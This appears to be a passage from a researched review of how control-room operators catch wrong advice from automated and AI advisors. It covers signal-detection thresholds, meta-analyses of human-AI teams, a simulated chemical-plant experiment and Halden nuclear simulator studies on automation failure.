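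When an operator checks advice, the signal to detect is wrong advice, so the catch rate is the hit rate and the wrong-override rate is the false-alarm rate. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives the formula for the best threshold. Applied to wrong advice, the threshold is (1 − e)/e multiplied by the ratio of harms, where e is the advisor's error rate. This is the same expression as the break-even ratio. If the harms are equal and the advisor is wrong 5% of the time, an operator should reject advice only on evidence that is at least 19 times as likely if the advice is wrong as if it is right.

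An operator with a d′ of 2 would judge about 84% of cases correctly if right and wrong advice were equally common. The table shows how this operator would do with that advisor at different thresholds. In the last column, following wrong advice counts as 10 units of harm and rejecting correct advice as 1.

| Operator's threshold (illustrative) | Catch rate | Wrong-override rate | Errors per 1,000 | Harm per 1,000 |
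|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never rejects advice | 0% | 0% | 50 | 500 |
| Rejects on any evidence that favours "wrong" | 84% | 16% | 159 | 230 |
| Best if both mistakes do equal harm | 32% | 0.7% | 40 | 347 |
| Best if following wrong advice does ten times the harm | 75% | 9% | 101 | 213 |

The operator's skill is the same in every row. An operator who wanted to make as few errors as possible would follow about two thirds of the wrong advice, so a low catch rate does not by itself prove complacency. If following wrong advice does much more harm than overriding correct advice, the same operator should reject advice far more often, even though this means many more wrong overrides.

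The advisor also has a threshold, which matters most for alarm prediction. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled a person and an automatic monitor watching partly correlated, noisy signals, with power-plant control rooms among their examples. Designers usually set the monitor's threshold to give the best mix of detections and false alarms for the monitor alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best for the pair, and that adjusting it to the operator's workload could bring large gains. A supplier that tunes its prediction software only on historical plant data would repeat the practice they criticised.

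In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is acting when a warning system gives a warning, from reliance, which is leaving things alone when it stays silent. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance to omission errors. An operator can have one problem without the other, for instance by dismissing most warnings while assuming that silence means all is well. Silence also has its own break-even ratio. If silence is wrong once in 1,000 times, the ratio is 999 before weighting for harm, so checking a silent advisor is worthwhile only if a missed fault is very serious.

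### How much two detectors can gain

Even an operator who combines their own judgement with an aid's advice perfectly may add little to the aid's accuracy. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best performance a person could reach with an aid that gives only yes-or-no answers, assuming that the two have independent information. If each has a sensitivity (d′) of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3. If the aid has a d′ of 2 and the person 1, the pair reaches only 2.06. With equally common signals and non-signals, that would raise accuracy from about 84% for the aid alone to 85%. The pair could do better if the aid passed on its full evidence, because the limit would then be the square root of the sum of the two squared sensitivities, or about 2.24 in this case. All these gains shrink if the person's and the aid's information is correlated.

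People usually fall well short of these limits. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) asked participants to judge whether images of random dots contained more orange or more blue. An aid that was right 93% of the time gave its answer first. Participants knew the aid's accuracy and learned after each trial whether their own answer had been correct.

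In the first experiment, with 40 participants, accuracy rose from about 84% without the aid to 90% with it. Participants would have reached 93% by copying the aid every time, so they relied on it too little. Two more experiments, with 37 and 36 people, gave much the same result. Displaying the strength of the aid's evidence made no clear difference, nor did awarding points for correct answers.

This looks like the opposite of automation bias, and the tasks may explain the difference. People looking at coloured dots form an opinion at once and have nothing further to check, whereas participants in Manzey and colleagues' microworld had to look for reasons to disagree. The charging leak is more like the microworld, so over-reliance seems the greater worry. Operators who already hold a firm view of the plant could still show the under-reliance seen with the dots.

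Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, repeated the comparison with aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the two more reliable aids improved performance. But participants came closest to the best possible use of an aid when it was barely better than chance, and fell furthest short when it was most reliable. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* and *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) also report inefficient use in more realistic tasks.

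### Does the pair beat the better of the two?

The broadest evidence on AI comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. The paper reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, which is expressed in standard deviations.

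People with AI did better than people alone (effect size g = 0.64), but worse than people or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27) in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. Those tasks are closer than writing or drawing to what an operator does with an advisor's proposal.

"When combinations of humans and AI are useful", a meta-analysis, reports that adding a person to an AI improved results only when the person was the better of the two alone. In those cases the pair beat the person alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns with an AI that was 73% accurate. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below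 the AI's own score. People classifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The dot experiments point to a simpler explanation, that people give moderate weight to most aids, which is about right for a weak aid but too little for a strong one. Both explanations could be true, and under either one, operators are most likely to waste the advantage of an advisor that clearly outperforms them.

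An update reached the same overall conclusion for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier study. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35, or −0.20 without outliers). The second comparison uses only 54 experiments, because most studies never tested the AI alone. The researchers made only small checks of the agents' work. They also wrote the original study, so this is not an independent replication.

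Results varied widely in both analyses, so neither average can predict what would happen in a particular control room. The update also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though it could not show that this division of labour was the cause. An operator who looks for evidence the advisor lacks is dividing the work in roughly this way.

Comparing the pair with the better of the two also requires knowing which is better, and for a rare leak nobody may know. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people alone are the appropriate comparison where law or safety rules out full automation. They also note that many experiments measured only overall accuracy, which hides rare but very damaging errors. In the illustrative table of thresholds, the operator who catches 75% of wrong advice makes twice as many errors as the advisor alone but does less than half the harm,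 so that operator's check would count as a failure if only accuracy were scored.

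## What happened when people in simulated control rooms were given AI advice?

To apply this arithmetic to a real advisor, a plant would need a catch rate and a wrong-override rate from people doing control-room work. A research group from Turin, Dublin and elsewhere came fairly close to those conditions by testing a working AI advisor in a simulated chemical plant. The experiment provides good evidence on speed and weaker evidence on workload and situation awareness, but it cannot provide a catch rate because its published accounts describe no deliberately wrong advice.

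### A formaldehyde plant with three faults

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The 92 volunteers had an average age of 25. Most were master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino, and a few were doctoral students or professors. Each sat at three screens, with an overview of the plant in the middle, diagrams of its sections on the left and a support display on the right. The support display listed the alarms, of which the plant had 80.

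The groups, of 23 people each, differed in the help they received:

| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All in white | On paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

Each group had one more feature than the group before it, so the effect of the advisor is the difference between groups 3 and 4.

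After a short video and 30 to 45 minutes of training, every participant dealt with the same three faults, from easiest to hardest. Each run lasted 15 to 18 minutes. The first two faults affect the methanol tank, which needs nitrogen to flow in to maintain its pressure as methanol is pumped out. In scenario 1, the automatic pressure control fails and the nitrogen stops. The participant has to switch the valve to manual and set the flow by hand before air gets into the tank or the tank implodes. In scenario 2, the nitrogen supply itself fails. The participant has to switch to a backup that starts slowly, and run the methanol pump at lower power in the meantime.

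Scenario 3 is different because nobody can repair the failure from the control room. A temperature control fails in the section that recovers heat from the reactor, the manual cooling control doesn't work either, and alarms arrive in a flood. The participant is supposed to call a supervisor, who sends a field operator, and then keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute.

### How the advisor chose what to recommend

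The advisor was built around a dynamic influence diagram, a network of linked quantities. Some are uncertain, such as the tank pressure or the type of fault. Others are choices, such as whether to run the valve automatically or by hand, or the costs of possible outcomes. Probabilities describe how each quantity depends on the ones linked to it, and the designers derived many of these probabilities from the physics of the plant. The diagram is "dynamic" because it repeats the network for successive moments, in this case ten one-minute steps, so the advisor could estimate how a choice would affect the tank over the next ten minutes.

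The advisor detects a fault by looking for readings that don't fit together. In automatic mode, for example, the nitrogen flow should be about 4 cubic metres an hour. If it is far lower, the software looks for a fault that would explain the mismatch. It then compares the possible actions by their expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | evidence)

Here a is an action, h is a possible state of the plant, U is the value of taking that action in that state, and P is the probability of the state given the readings. The sum is over all possible states. In a made-up example, losing the tank would cost $1 million, and the chance of losing it is 10% at a low nitrogen setting and 1% at a higher one. The expected losses are $100,000 and $10,000, so the advisor recommends the higher setting.

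The diagram recommends a range, for example a flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program then picks an exact value, such as 5.6. It learned to do this by reinforcement learning (trial and error in a simulation), with a reward that shrank as the process moved away from its target. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, explain that operators see the exact value only if it falls within the diagram's range. This is a sensible safeguard against a bad value from the second program, but it doesn't protect against a wrong diagnosis, because the range depends on the diagnosis too.

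Scenario 2 shows how a wrong diagnosis can arise. A failed supply and a failed controller both produce low flow, so the advisor first diagnoses a failed controller and recommends manual operation. If flow is still low ten seconds later, it changes the diagnosis to a failed supply and recommends the backup. This is the closest the experiment came to wrong advice, but it was a weak test because switching to manual is a normal first step in the procedure and does little harm, and the advisor soon corrects its diagnosis.

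The advisor was also tested only on faults that its designers had prepared it for, an advantage it would not have in a real plant. Modelling the whole process was too big a job, so the designers modelled the tank and built a separate small model just for scenario 3.

Participants saw the result in a suggestion box, which listed the fault, its consequences and a few steps to take. They could follow the suggestion, use the on-screen procedures or combine the two.

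### Faster recovery, but no clear drop in failures

The main results are in *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), which analyses data from 87 of the participants, including 21 each in groups 3 and 4. The table compares the group with the advisor to the group that had only on-screen procedures. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the advisor had no effect.

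| Measure | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until first switching to manual control | Shorter (p < 0.001) | Shorter (p < 0.001) | No clear difference (p = 0.153) |
| Time until the low-pressure alarm cleared | Shorter (p < 0.001) | Shorter (p < 0.001) | Not applicable |
| Number of alarms | Fewer (p < 0.001) | Fewer (p = 0.008) | No clear difference (p = 0.386) |
| Procedures opened | Fewer (p < 0.001) | No clear difference (p = 0.535) | No clear difference (p = 0.136) |
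| Share of participants who failed | No difference (p = 1) | No difference (p = 1) | No clear difference (p = 0.176) |

The gain in speed on the two tank faults seems reliable. The consequences for the plant were also milder with the advisor in scenario 2 (p = 0.004), and participants set the pump more accurately. Amazu and colleagues also report better "overall performance" with the advisor in both scenarios, but they graded this by recovery time, so it mostly repeats the finding on speed.

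It is less clear why people were faster. The advisor could detect a fault before the first alarm went off, so group 4 had a head start. A simple early warning that the nitrogen flow was low, without any diagnosis or advice, might have produced some of the same gain. The experiment had no group with such a warning, so it can't show how much of the gain came from knowing sooner rather than from being told what to do.

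The lack of a difference in failures is weak evidence too, because the groups were small. Even if the advisor had cut the failure rate from 30% to 10%, an experiment with 21 people in each group would have detected the drop well under half the time. So the advisor may have prevented some failures even though the experiment didn't detect a difference.

Colouring alarms by priority, a much simpler feature, was the only one that significantly reduced failures. In scenario 3, people with coloured alarms failed less often than people whose alarms were all white (p = 0.034), and they kept the reactor under control for longer. I would not be surprised if this held up, given how hard it is to find the important alarm in a flood, but the p-value is not very strong evidence. The researchers made about 30 comparisons between each pair of groups, and one or two of those would come out significant by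 chance.

The advisor made almost no measurable difference in scenario 3, where help mattered most. Amazu and colleagues conclude that its usefulness may be limited in very demanding situations and warn against relying on it too much. Other factors may also explain the result. The repair had to happen in the field, so even perfect advice could only give participants more time. The advice was also hard to carry out. In simulations by Abbas and colleagues, the recommended cooling setting swings up and down, which would require constant adjustment from someone also facing a flood of alarms. Participants may also have been tired, because scenario 3 always came last.

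### Did people understand the plant less well?

Abbas and colleagues compared the workload of 47 people, some with the advisor and some without, using the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration. These seem to be largely the same people as groups 3 and 4, so the results are not independent confirmation. The group with the advisor reported a lower workload on average, but the difference in overall score was not significant. Of the six parts, only frustration differed significantly. Heart rates were slightly lower with the advisor, but skin conductance, which tends to rise with stress, was higher. The safest conclusion is that the advisor made the work less frustrating.

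After each scenario, participants rated their own situation awareness in a questionnaire, and the two groups did not differ significantly. An observer also tested their awareness during the scenario by asking what was happening, why, and what they expected to happen next, and scored each answer from 1 to 5. The group with the advisor did significantly worse on these live questions.

One would expect this if people learn less about the plant when they are given a diagnosis than when they work it out themselves. Abbas and colleagues write in their abstract and conclusion that awareness increased, but report in their results and discussion that it fell. The results section seems more reliable.

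But some of the drop in awareness could come from how the researchers measured it. Observers asked people without the advisor which alarm they should check first and why the pressure alarm had gone off. For people with the advisor, the script added or substituted questions about the advice, such as what the suggestion was about and whether it was clear. People with the advisor also heard the first question as early as the second minute, whereas many of the others heard it around the sixth, when they had had longer to study the plant. The observers must also have known which group they were scoring.

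### Why some people ignored the advice

*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports what the observers saw. It gives few counts, so it is hard to know how common each behaviour was, but the observations help to explain the numbers.

Several participants did not notice the AI's suggestion at first. Others noticed it but skipped a crucial step and failed to fix the problem. Many preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI advisor only when they realised they had no time to work through a procedure properly.

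Some participants tried to follow the written procedure and the advisor at the same time and got confused. The advisor's steps were a shortened version of the procedure, adapted to the current state of the plant. The written procedure began with troubleshooting, followed by control actions and then a check of the result, while the advisor went more or less directly to the action. A reader comparing the two could easily mistake a missing step for a disagreement. When participants thought the two conflicted, they stopped using the advisor and trusted it less.

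If the advice was correct, these overrides were wrong. They happened because two parts of the interface described the same remedy differently, and had little to do with the participants' ability to judge the plant. A control room with approved written procedures could have the same problem, and it would probably be worse there, because the operators have trained on those procedures for years and may have to follow them.

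After scenario 2, people with paper procedures and prioritised alarms rated the support from their procedures at 4.57 out of 5, compared with 3.98 in the group that also had the AI advisor. Amazu and colleagues report this difference as significant. They suggest that the AI group still relied on the procedures because people need time to trust a new technology. Participants had only an hour of training and an hour of use to develop that trust.

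### Lessons for the interface

Some of the problems had nothing to do with AI. One participant meant to close a diagram but pressed the emergency shutdown, because both buttons were blue. In scenario 3 the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none managed to ignore the other alarms. Participants also struggled with instructions to wait for an unspecified time, and with procedures that referred them to a second procedure.

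From these observations, Amazu and colleagues drew up a list of recommendations:

- Use the same names and the same number of decimal places in the procedures and on the displays.
- Give exact waiting times.
- Open the right procedure when the operator double-clicks an alarm.
- Keep the emergency shutdown away from buttons that people use all the time.
- Tell operators whether an action is working, since participants who were unsure often abandoned the right remedy and tried something else.

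The paper's advice about the AI itself is more debatable. It recommends that the interface should not show suggestions immediately, that operators should choose whether to see them, and that operators should rely on their own judgement first. This would keep the operator's opinion independent, which makes a disagreement with the AI informative. But much of the AI's measured benefit came from speed, and operators would lose some of that benefit if they waited to ask for advice. The experiment did not test delayed suggestions, so the recommendation is a reasonable guess.

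As a compromise, the system could alert the operator to the abnormal nitrogen flow at once but show its diagnosis only when asked. The operator would still get the early warning and would be left to think about the cause.

### Following the advice as a measure of success

Using eye-tracking, Abbas and colleagues found that the group with the advisor looked more at the suggestion box and less at the procedures. Within that group, some people followed only the suggestions, some followed only the procedures, and some used the procedures to check the suggestions.

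The researchers also measured how far each person's settings departed from the values that the learned program recommended. Larger departures went with slower recovery and poorer answers to the live questions. But the researchers treated the recommended value as optimal and counted any departure from it as an error, so this result is not independent evidence that people should follow the advice more closely. Their assumption may be fair in a simulation where the advice is known to be good, but in a plant the same measure would count an operator who correctly rejected bad advice as having made a mistake.

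Participants' trust ratings did not reliably match their behaviour. In one comparison of two participants, the one who had relied on the procedures and failed gave the AI the higher trust score. The researchers suspect this person thought afterwards that following the advice would have worked better.

Their main addition to the advisor is a program that predicts when the operator is about to fail. It uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that infers an unseen condition from a series of observations, in this case process readings, alarms and the operator's actions, such as opening a procedure or switching to manual. In scenario 3 the model identified who would fail with 95.8% accuracy, in some cases well before the failure. The researchers propose that a system could use such a prediction to alert a supervisor, or to take over if the operator agrees.

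That figure needs some caution because it would correspond to 46 correct predictions out of 48 people, and the researchers seem to have tuned and scored the model on the same participants. A model can fit a small group very well and do much worse with new people. The researchers also made the predictions after the experiment, so nobody has yet seen how an operator would react to a warning that failure is likely.

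### Evidence from nuclear tasks

An older experiment with a nuclear task had similar results. Hsieh and colleagues gave 32 graduate students a system that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. According to the summary by Abbas and colleagues, it reduced errors and decision time by 25% and increased accuracy by 18%. The students also reported a lower mental workload. The system relied on a database of symptoms, so it was an older type of decision aid, not a learned advisor. Abbas and colleagues do not mention any deliberately wrong advice.

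Kang and Lee proposed a system for the first minutes of a nuclear emergency. In their scenario tests, it reduced the number of tasks by 95%, but we cannot tell from this figure whether an operator would notice if the system misdiagnosed the emergency.

PRO-AID, the Idaho National Laboratory's advisor, is closer to what a reactor crew might use, and the Palo Verde operators who tried it in a simulator had the right expertise. To measure how often they caught its errors, the experimenters would have to make it mark the wrong section of pipe in some runs, while the sump level and radiation monitors still showed where the leak was.

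### What students can tell us in an hour

The formaldehyde experiment could easily have included wrong advice, but one wrong suggestion per person would not have given a precise catch rate. If 13 of the 21 people in the AI group had caught it, the rate would have been 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 41% to 79%. A useful estimate would need more people or several wrong suggestions each. But after several in one hour, participants would soon become suspicious and catch a larger share of errors than operators would in a plant where the advisor is rarely wrong.

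Students are good enough test subjects for some purposes. If they overlook a suggestion box or confuse two blue buttons, a professional under pressure could do the same, and it is much cheaper to find this out before bringing in a licensed crew. The comparison between groups is also reasonably fair, since all the participants were beginners.

The size of the benefit is harder to generalise from students to experienced operators. A student has to search for the right procedure, so an advisor that supplies the steps saves a lot of time. An experienced operator may already know what to do about a failed nitrogen valve, so the same advice would save less time. Experience could also help an operator recognise bad advice, but the experiment can't show how much. The participants also worked alone, whereas in a nuclear control room a colleague might question advice that the person at the panel accepted.

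The short sessions are at least as important a limitation. Participants knew that something would go wrong within minutes, and they encountered the advisor during only three faults, so the experiment cannot show how they would treat it after months of correct advice.

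## Do operators notice when the machine is wrong?

The formaldehyde experiment could not show whether operators notice wrong advice, because its advisor gave no deliberately wrong advice. Research on older automation comes closer, since experimenters have been making machines fail on purpose for decades. Much of it is about whether people cope worse with a failure when the machine had been doing more of their work. Researchers who think they do rely mainly on laboratory experiments with students, while their main critics rely on simulator experiments with professional reactor operators. These experiments tested conventional automation and decision aids, not today's AI advisors.

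### The lumberjack effect

The lumberjack effect is psychologists' name for the claim that more automation helps more in routine work and hurts more when it fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. The usual explanation is that operators who leave more of the work to a machine lose situation awareness, so they have more to catch up on if it stops working during a leak.

The main evidence is a meta-analysis from 2014. It combined 18 studies, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation (DOA), according to *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the meta-analysis.

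Few of the 18 studies reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used rankings instead. For each study, the researchers ranked the versions of the automation from least to most automated, and then ranked them again by their results. Versions whose results did not differ significantly shared a rank. Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree, from −1 for exactly opposite to +1 for identical:

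τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / √(pairs untied in ranking 1 × pairs untied in ranking 2)

Suppose a study compares three aids, and the most automated one gives significantly better results than the other two, which don't differ significantly from each other. The more automated aid does better in two of the three pairs and the third pair is tied, so tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82. The researchers averaged tau across studies.

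| Measure | Studies | Average tau with more automation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance in routine work | 16 | +0.51 | < 0.001 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Performance on other tasks in routine work | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

All five results are in the direction that the lumberjack effect predicts, but only the benefit in routine work is strong. The tests were one-tailed, meaning they could detect an effect only in the predicted direction. An ordinary two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.06 for performance after a breakdown and 0.10 for situation awareness. Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect. A value of −0.34 could mean that people took a few seconds longer to respond or that they lost control of the process.

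The most relevant finding for an AI advisor comes from six studies in which the more automated version helped to choose an action as well as analysing information. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but the figures for the individual studies suggest that this is an average of only two experiments, both from Manzey's group in Berlin. The other four studies seem not to have measured performance after a breakdown. The correlation is therefore a weaker reason than it first appears for letting an advisor name the leaking section but not the valve to close.

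A breakdown is also different from wrong advice. In the meta-analysis, it meant that the automation stopped working and participants had to take over. The researchers counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness, and grouped it with the results of questionnaires and other tests, so we cannot get the catch rate from the meta-analysis. The distinction matters in one of the 18 studies, Manzey and colleagues' life-support microworld. People who had worked with more automation tended to do worse when they had to manage without it, but they followed the wrong diagnosis about equally often with all three versions of the aid.

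### Licensed crews and a stuck valve

Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 studies used anyone other than students. Two tested military personnel, one tested air traffic controllers and one tested airline pilots. Three of the four measured situation awareness and found no effect of more automation. Only the study of controllers measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no significant effect either. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the lumberjack effect has little support in complex work. But these studies were small. One of the military studies had six participants and the other had three in each condition, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

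Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported a 2002 experiment at Halden in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. It tested licensed operators in a full-scope simulator, a replica control room driven by a model of the whole plant. Each of the eight crews of three worked with a computerised procedure system at all four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was manual.

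In each run, the crew first spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The crew was supposed to stop the flow by closing a separate block valve. Later a disturbance, such as a leak or the loss of a cooling pump, brought the relief system into use again. Finally the reactor tripped automatically, which exposed the stuck valve once more. Each of the four versions of the scenario had a different faulty valve and disturbance.

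| Measure | Lumberjack prediction for more automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Slower | No significant difference |
| Task performance | Worse | No significant difference |
| Workload | Lower | No significant difference |
| Situation awareness, by questionnaire | Worse | Better (p = 0.05) |
| Operators' ratings of cooperation with the automation | No explicit prediction | Worse (p = 0.01) |
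| Operators' ratings of being out of the loop | No explicit prediction | More difficulty (p < 0.01) |

A separate test for a steady rise in situation awareness gave stronger evidence, with p = 0.01. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

### Five objections to the experiment

Wickens and colleagues welcomed the use of professional operators but argued that the experiment was not a proper test. Their most important objection was that the fault was a stuck valve in the plant, while the procedure system that the experimenters had automated kept running. They would have wanted that system to stop working, suggest a wrong step or fail to report a critical condition.

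This objection holds for wrong advice. The stuck valve is still a realistic problem, because operators often have to cope with plant faults while the automation is working correctly. But the valve stopped the automated procedure from moving to its next step, and a stalled procedure gives the crew a hint that something is wrong. They get no such hint when an advisor confidently names the wrong section of pipe.

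The questionnaire may also be a poor measure of situation awareness. After each run, operators said how important eight process values had been, and the experimenters compared their answers with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experimenters later replied that the stuck valve had come up throughout the run, so operators had to keep it in mind. They also noted that an earlier Halden measure, based on where operators looked, correlated moderately with a standard test of awareness. That correlation supports the earlier measure more than the questionnaire, so the apparent gain in awareness deserves little weight. The experimenters are right, though, that the meta-analysis also used indirect measures of awareness.

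Wickens and colleagues think the experimenters dismissed the operators' ratings too easily. With more automation, operators reported more trouble working with the system and staying in the loop, as expected if the lumberjack effect is real. The ratings might also reflect dislike of an unfamiliar system. They are at least a warning, because experienced operators may notice a problem that doesn't show up in the measured performance of only eight crews.

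The small sample is a fair criticism of the original analysis. The experimenters responded by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series, and again found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They put the statistical power of the larger analysis at 94%, which makes a large effect unlikely. But power is calculated for an effect of a particular size, and a smaller effect could still matter in a reactor.

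The last objection is that the experiment did not measure routine performance. The lumberjack effect is a trade-off in which more automation improves routine performance but makes crews worse at handling failures, so a full test has to measure both. The objection is valid but less damaging than the others, because the people running a plant mainly want to know how crews handle failures, and the experiment did measure how they dealt with a fault.

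Another critic added that a stuck valve would hardly have surprised crews after the first run. The experimenters replied that even in later runs, many crews closed the block valve late or did not think of it. That shows the task remained hard, but the crews may still have been better prepared than they would be for a first failure in a real plant.

The same critic reviewed a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation and judged that 58% involved poor situation awareness or pilots who were out of the loop. So experienced professionals do have this problem outside the laboratory. But this list can't show whether more automation makes the problem more common, because it leaves out the flights on which pilots noticed the fault in time.

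The stuck-valve experiment is therefore decent evidence against a large, universal lumberjack effect, but very weak evidence that operators catch wrong advice. Wickens and colleagues say it is an open question whether the effect applies to real workplaces.

### Other simulator experiments at Halden

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) reanalysed four studies, including the stuck-valve experiment. In a similar experiment with automated procedures, run in a French simulator in 2002, more automation made routine work more efficient but had no effect on situation awareness, workload or performance after a failure. The statistics imply only six participants. Most were engineers, not licensed operators. They worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system.

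The study closest to a highly automated plant took place at Halden in 2009. Automation took the simulated reactor from a cold start to 50% power and did the basic monitoring, while the operators helped when something failed. They had never worked with automation that ran the whole plant. To find moments when they lost track of it, the researchers searched for poor performance and low situation awareness, and process experts pressed a button whenever a crew seemed out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases, and 127 in which the operators seemed to be in the loop. After reviewing the 17 in detail, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

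That conclusion surprised them, and it should reduce confidence in the idea that operators inevitably disengage from an automated plant. But the study was exploratory and designed mainly to test other things. It also doesn't appear to have compared these crews with crews who had less automation, so it can't show how much better or worse they would have done with less.

A study from 1998 raised doubts about ranking plants by their degree of automation. Experts had classified six realistic scenarios as high or low in automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm this by counting how often automatic devices operated and for how long, but they could get almost any classification depending on how they counted. It is much harder to say what "more automation" means in a plant with hundreds of controllers and safety devices than for a laboratory aid with three distinct versions.

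Two other experiments did make the automation itself malfunction. In *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs*, Britt, Skjerve and colleagues (2002) tested licensed operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator with two types of malfunction. One interface described the automation's activity explicitly in graphics and words, while the other left operators to infer it. In the first experiment, the choice of interface had no clear effect on how well operators and automation performed together, though the results pointed to specific design changes. In the second, it had a clear effect. The researchers used the results to recommend ways of giving explicit feedback. Whether professionals cope with a malfunction therefore seems to depend partly on what the interface shows them, and not only on how much the machine does.

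### What counts as a failure?

The argument over the stuck valve became one about how to define automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) argue that researchers define it either too narrowly or too broadly. A narrow definition covers little more than a machine that suddenly stops working. A very broad one includes anything the machine does that people did not expect, which makes it hard to know what an experiment has tested.

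*Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) reviews three aviation events that do not fit the narrow definition of automation failure, and gives the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example of the problem. The automation did what its designers intended, so by that definition it had not failed. That distinction would have been little help to the pilots, because the automation acted on unreliable input and became uncontrollable.

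Skraaning and Jamieson's classification has three groups of automation failures and a separate group for mistakes by people and organisations. Applied to an advisor for the charging leak, it might look like this:

| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Example with an AI advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | The machine loses a function or gives faulty output because of a programming error, broken hardware or a loss of power | The program freezes, and the screen continues to show "no fault" |
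| Systemic failure | The machine receives bad data, works outside the conditions it was designed for, or conflicts with other automation | A drifting flow meter makes section B appear to leak |
| Interaction breakdown | The machine misleads operators, hides what it is doing or stops them from acting | The advisor has stopped monitoring section A, but nothing on the screen says so |
| Human or organisational slip | People set up, understand or use the machine wrongly, often because of poor design or training | An engineer loads an out-of-date piping diagram |

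The systemic failures seem hardest to catch. Operators can see that a program has crashed, but an advisor with a bad flow reading can give a logical argument for the wrong answer. Other automation can also hide the evidence. If a controller automatically refills the tank that feeds the charging pumps, the level stays normal and the operator loses one of the signs of a leak.

Language models do not fit the classification well. When one invents a cause for the leak, nothing has broken and its input may be correct. This could be called an elementary failure, because the output is spurious, or an interaction breakdown, because it misleads the operator. How the error could be detected matters more than its label. If the model has misreported a correct diagnosis from PRO-AID, the operator can find the error by comparing the model's text with the original diagnosis. If PRO-AID itself has received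 a false reading, that comparison will not reveal it, because the two will agree.

The article drew 15 commentaries. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted to widen the subject to whole systems of several people and machines. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, proposed a complementary classification based on whether a task calls for skill, rules or deeper knowledge. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argued that human factors specialists should concentrate on how the interface conveys what the automation is doing, including in cases where the automation works as designed but an accident still follows.

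The last of these is the most practical suggestion for a control room, but an interface can only show information the system has. For example, it can show the operator that the advisor is not monitoring section A, but it can't warn that a flow meter has drifted unless something in the system has detected the drift.

Critics also objected that some of the groups overlap and that there is no evidence that operators respond differently to each. Skraaning and Jamieson agree that such evidence is needed. Skraaning said in October 2024 that Halden was preparing experiments on systemic failures in a simulator of a small modular reactor, with one operator at a time. In one kind of scenario, the automation keeps running toward its set goals without detecting that equipment has failed, which hides the failure from the operator.

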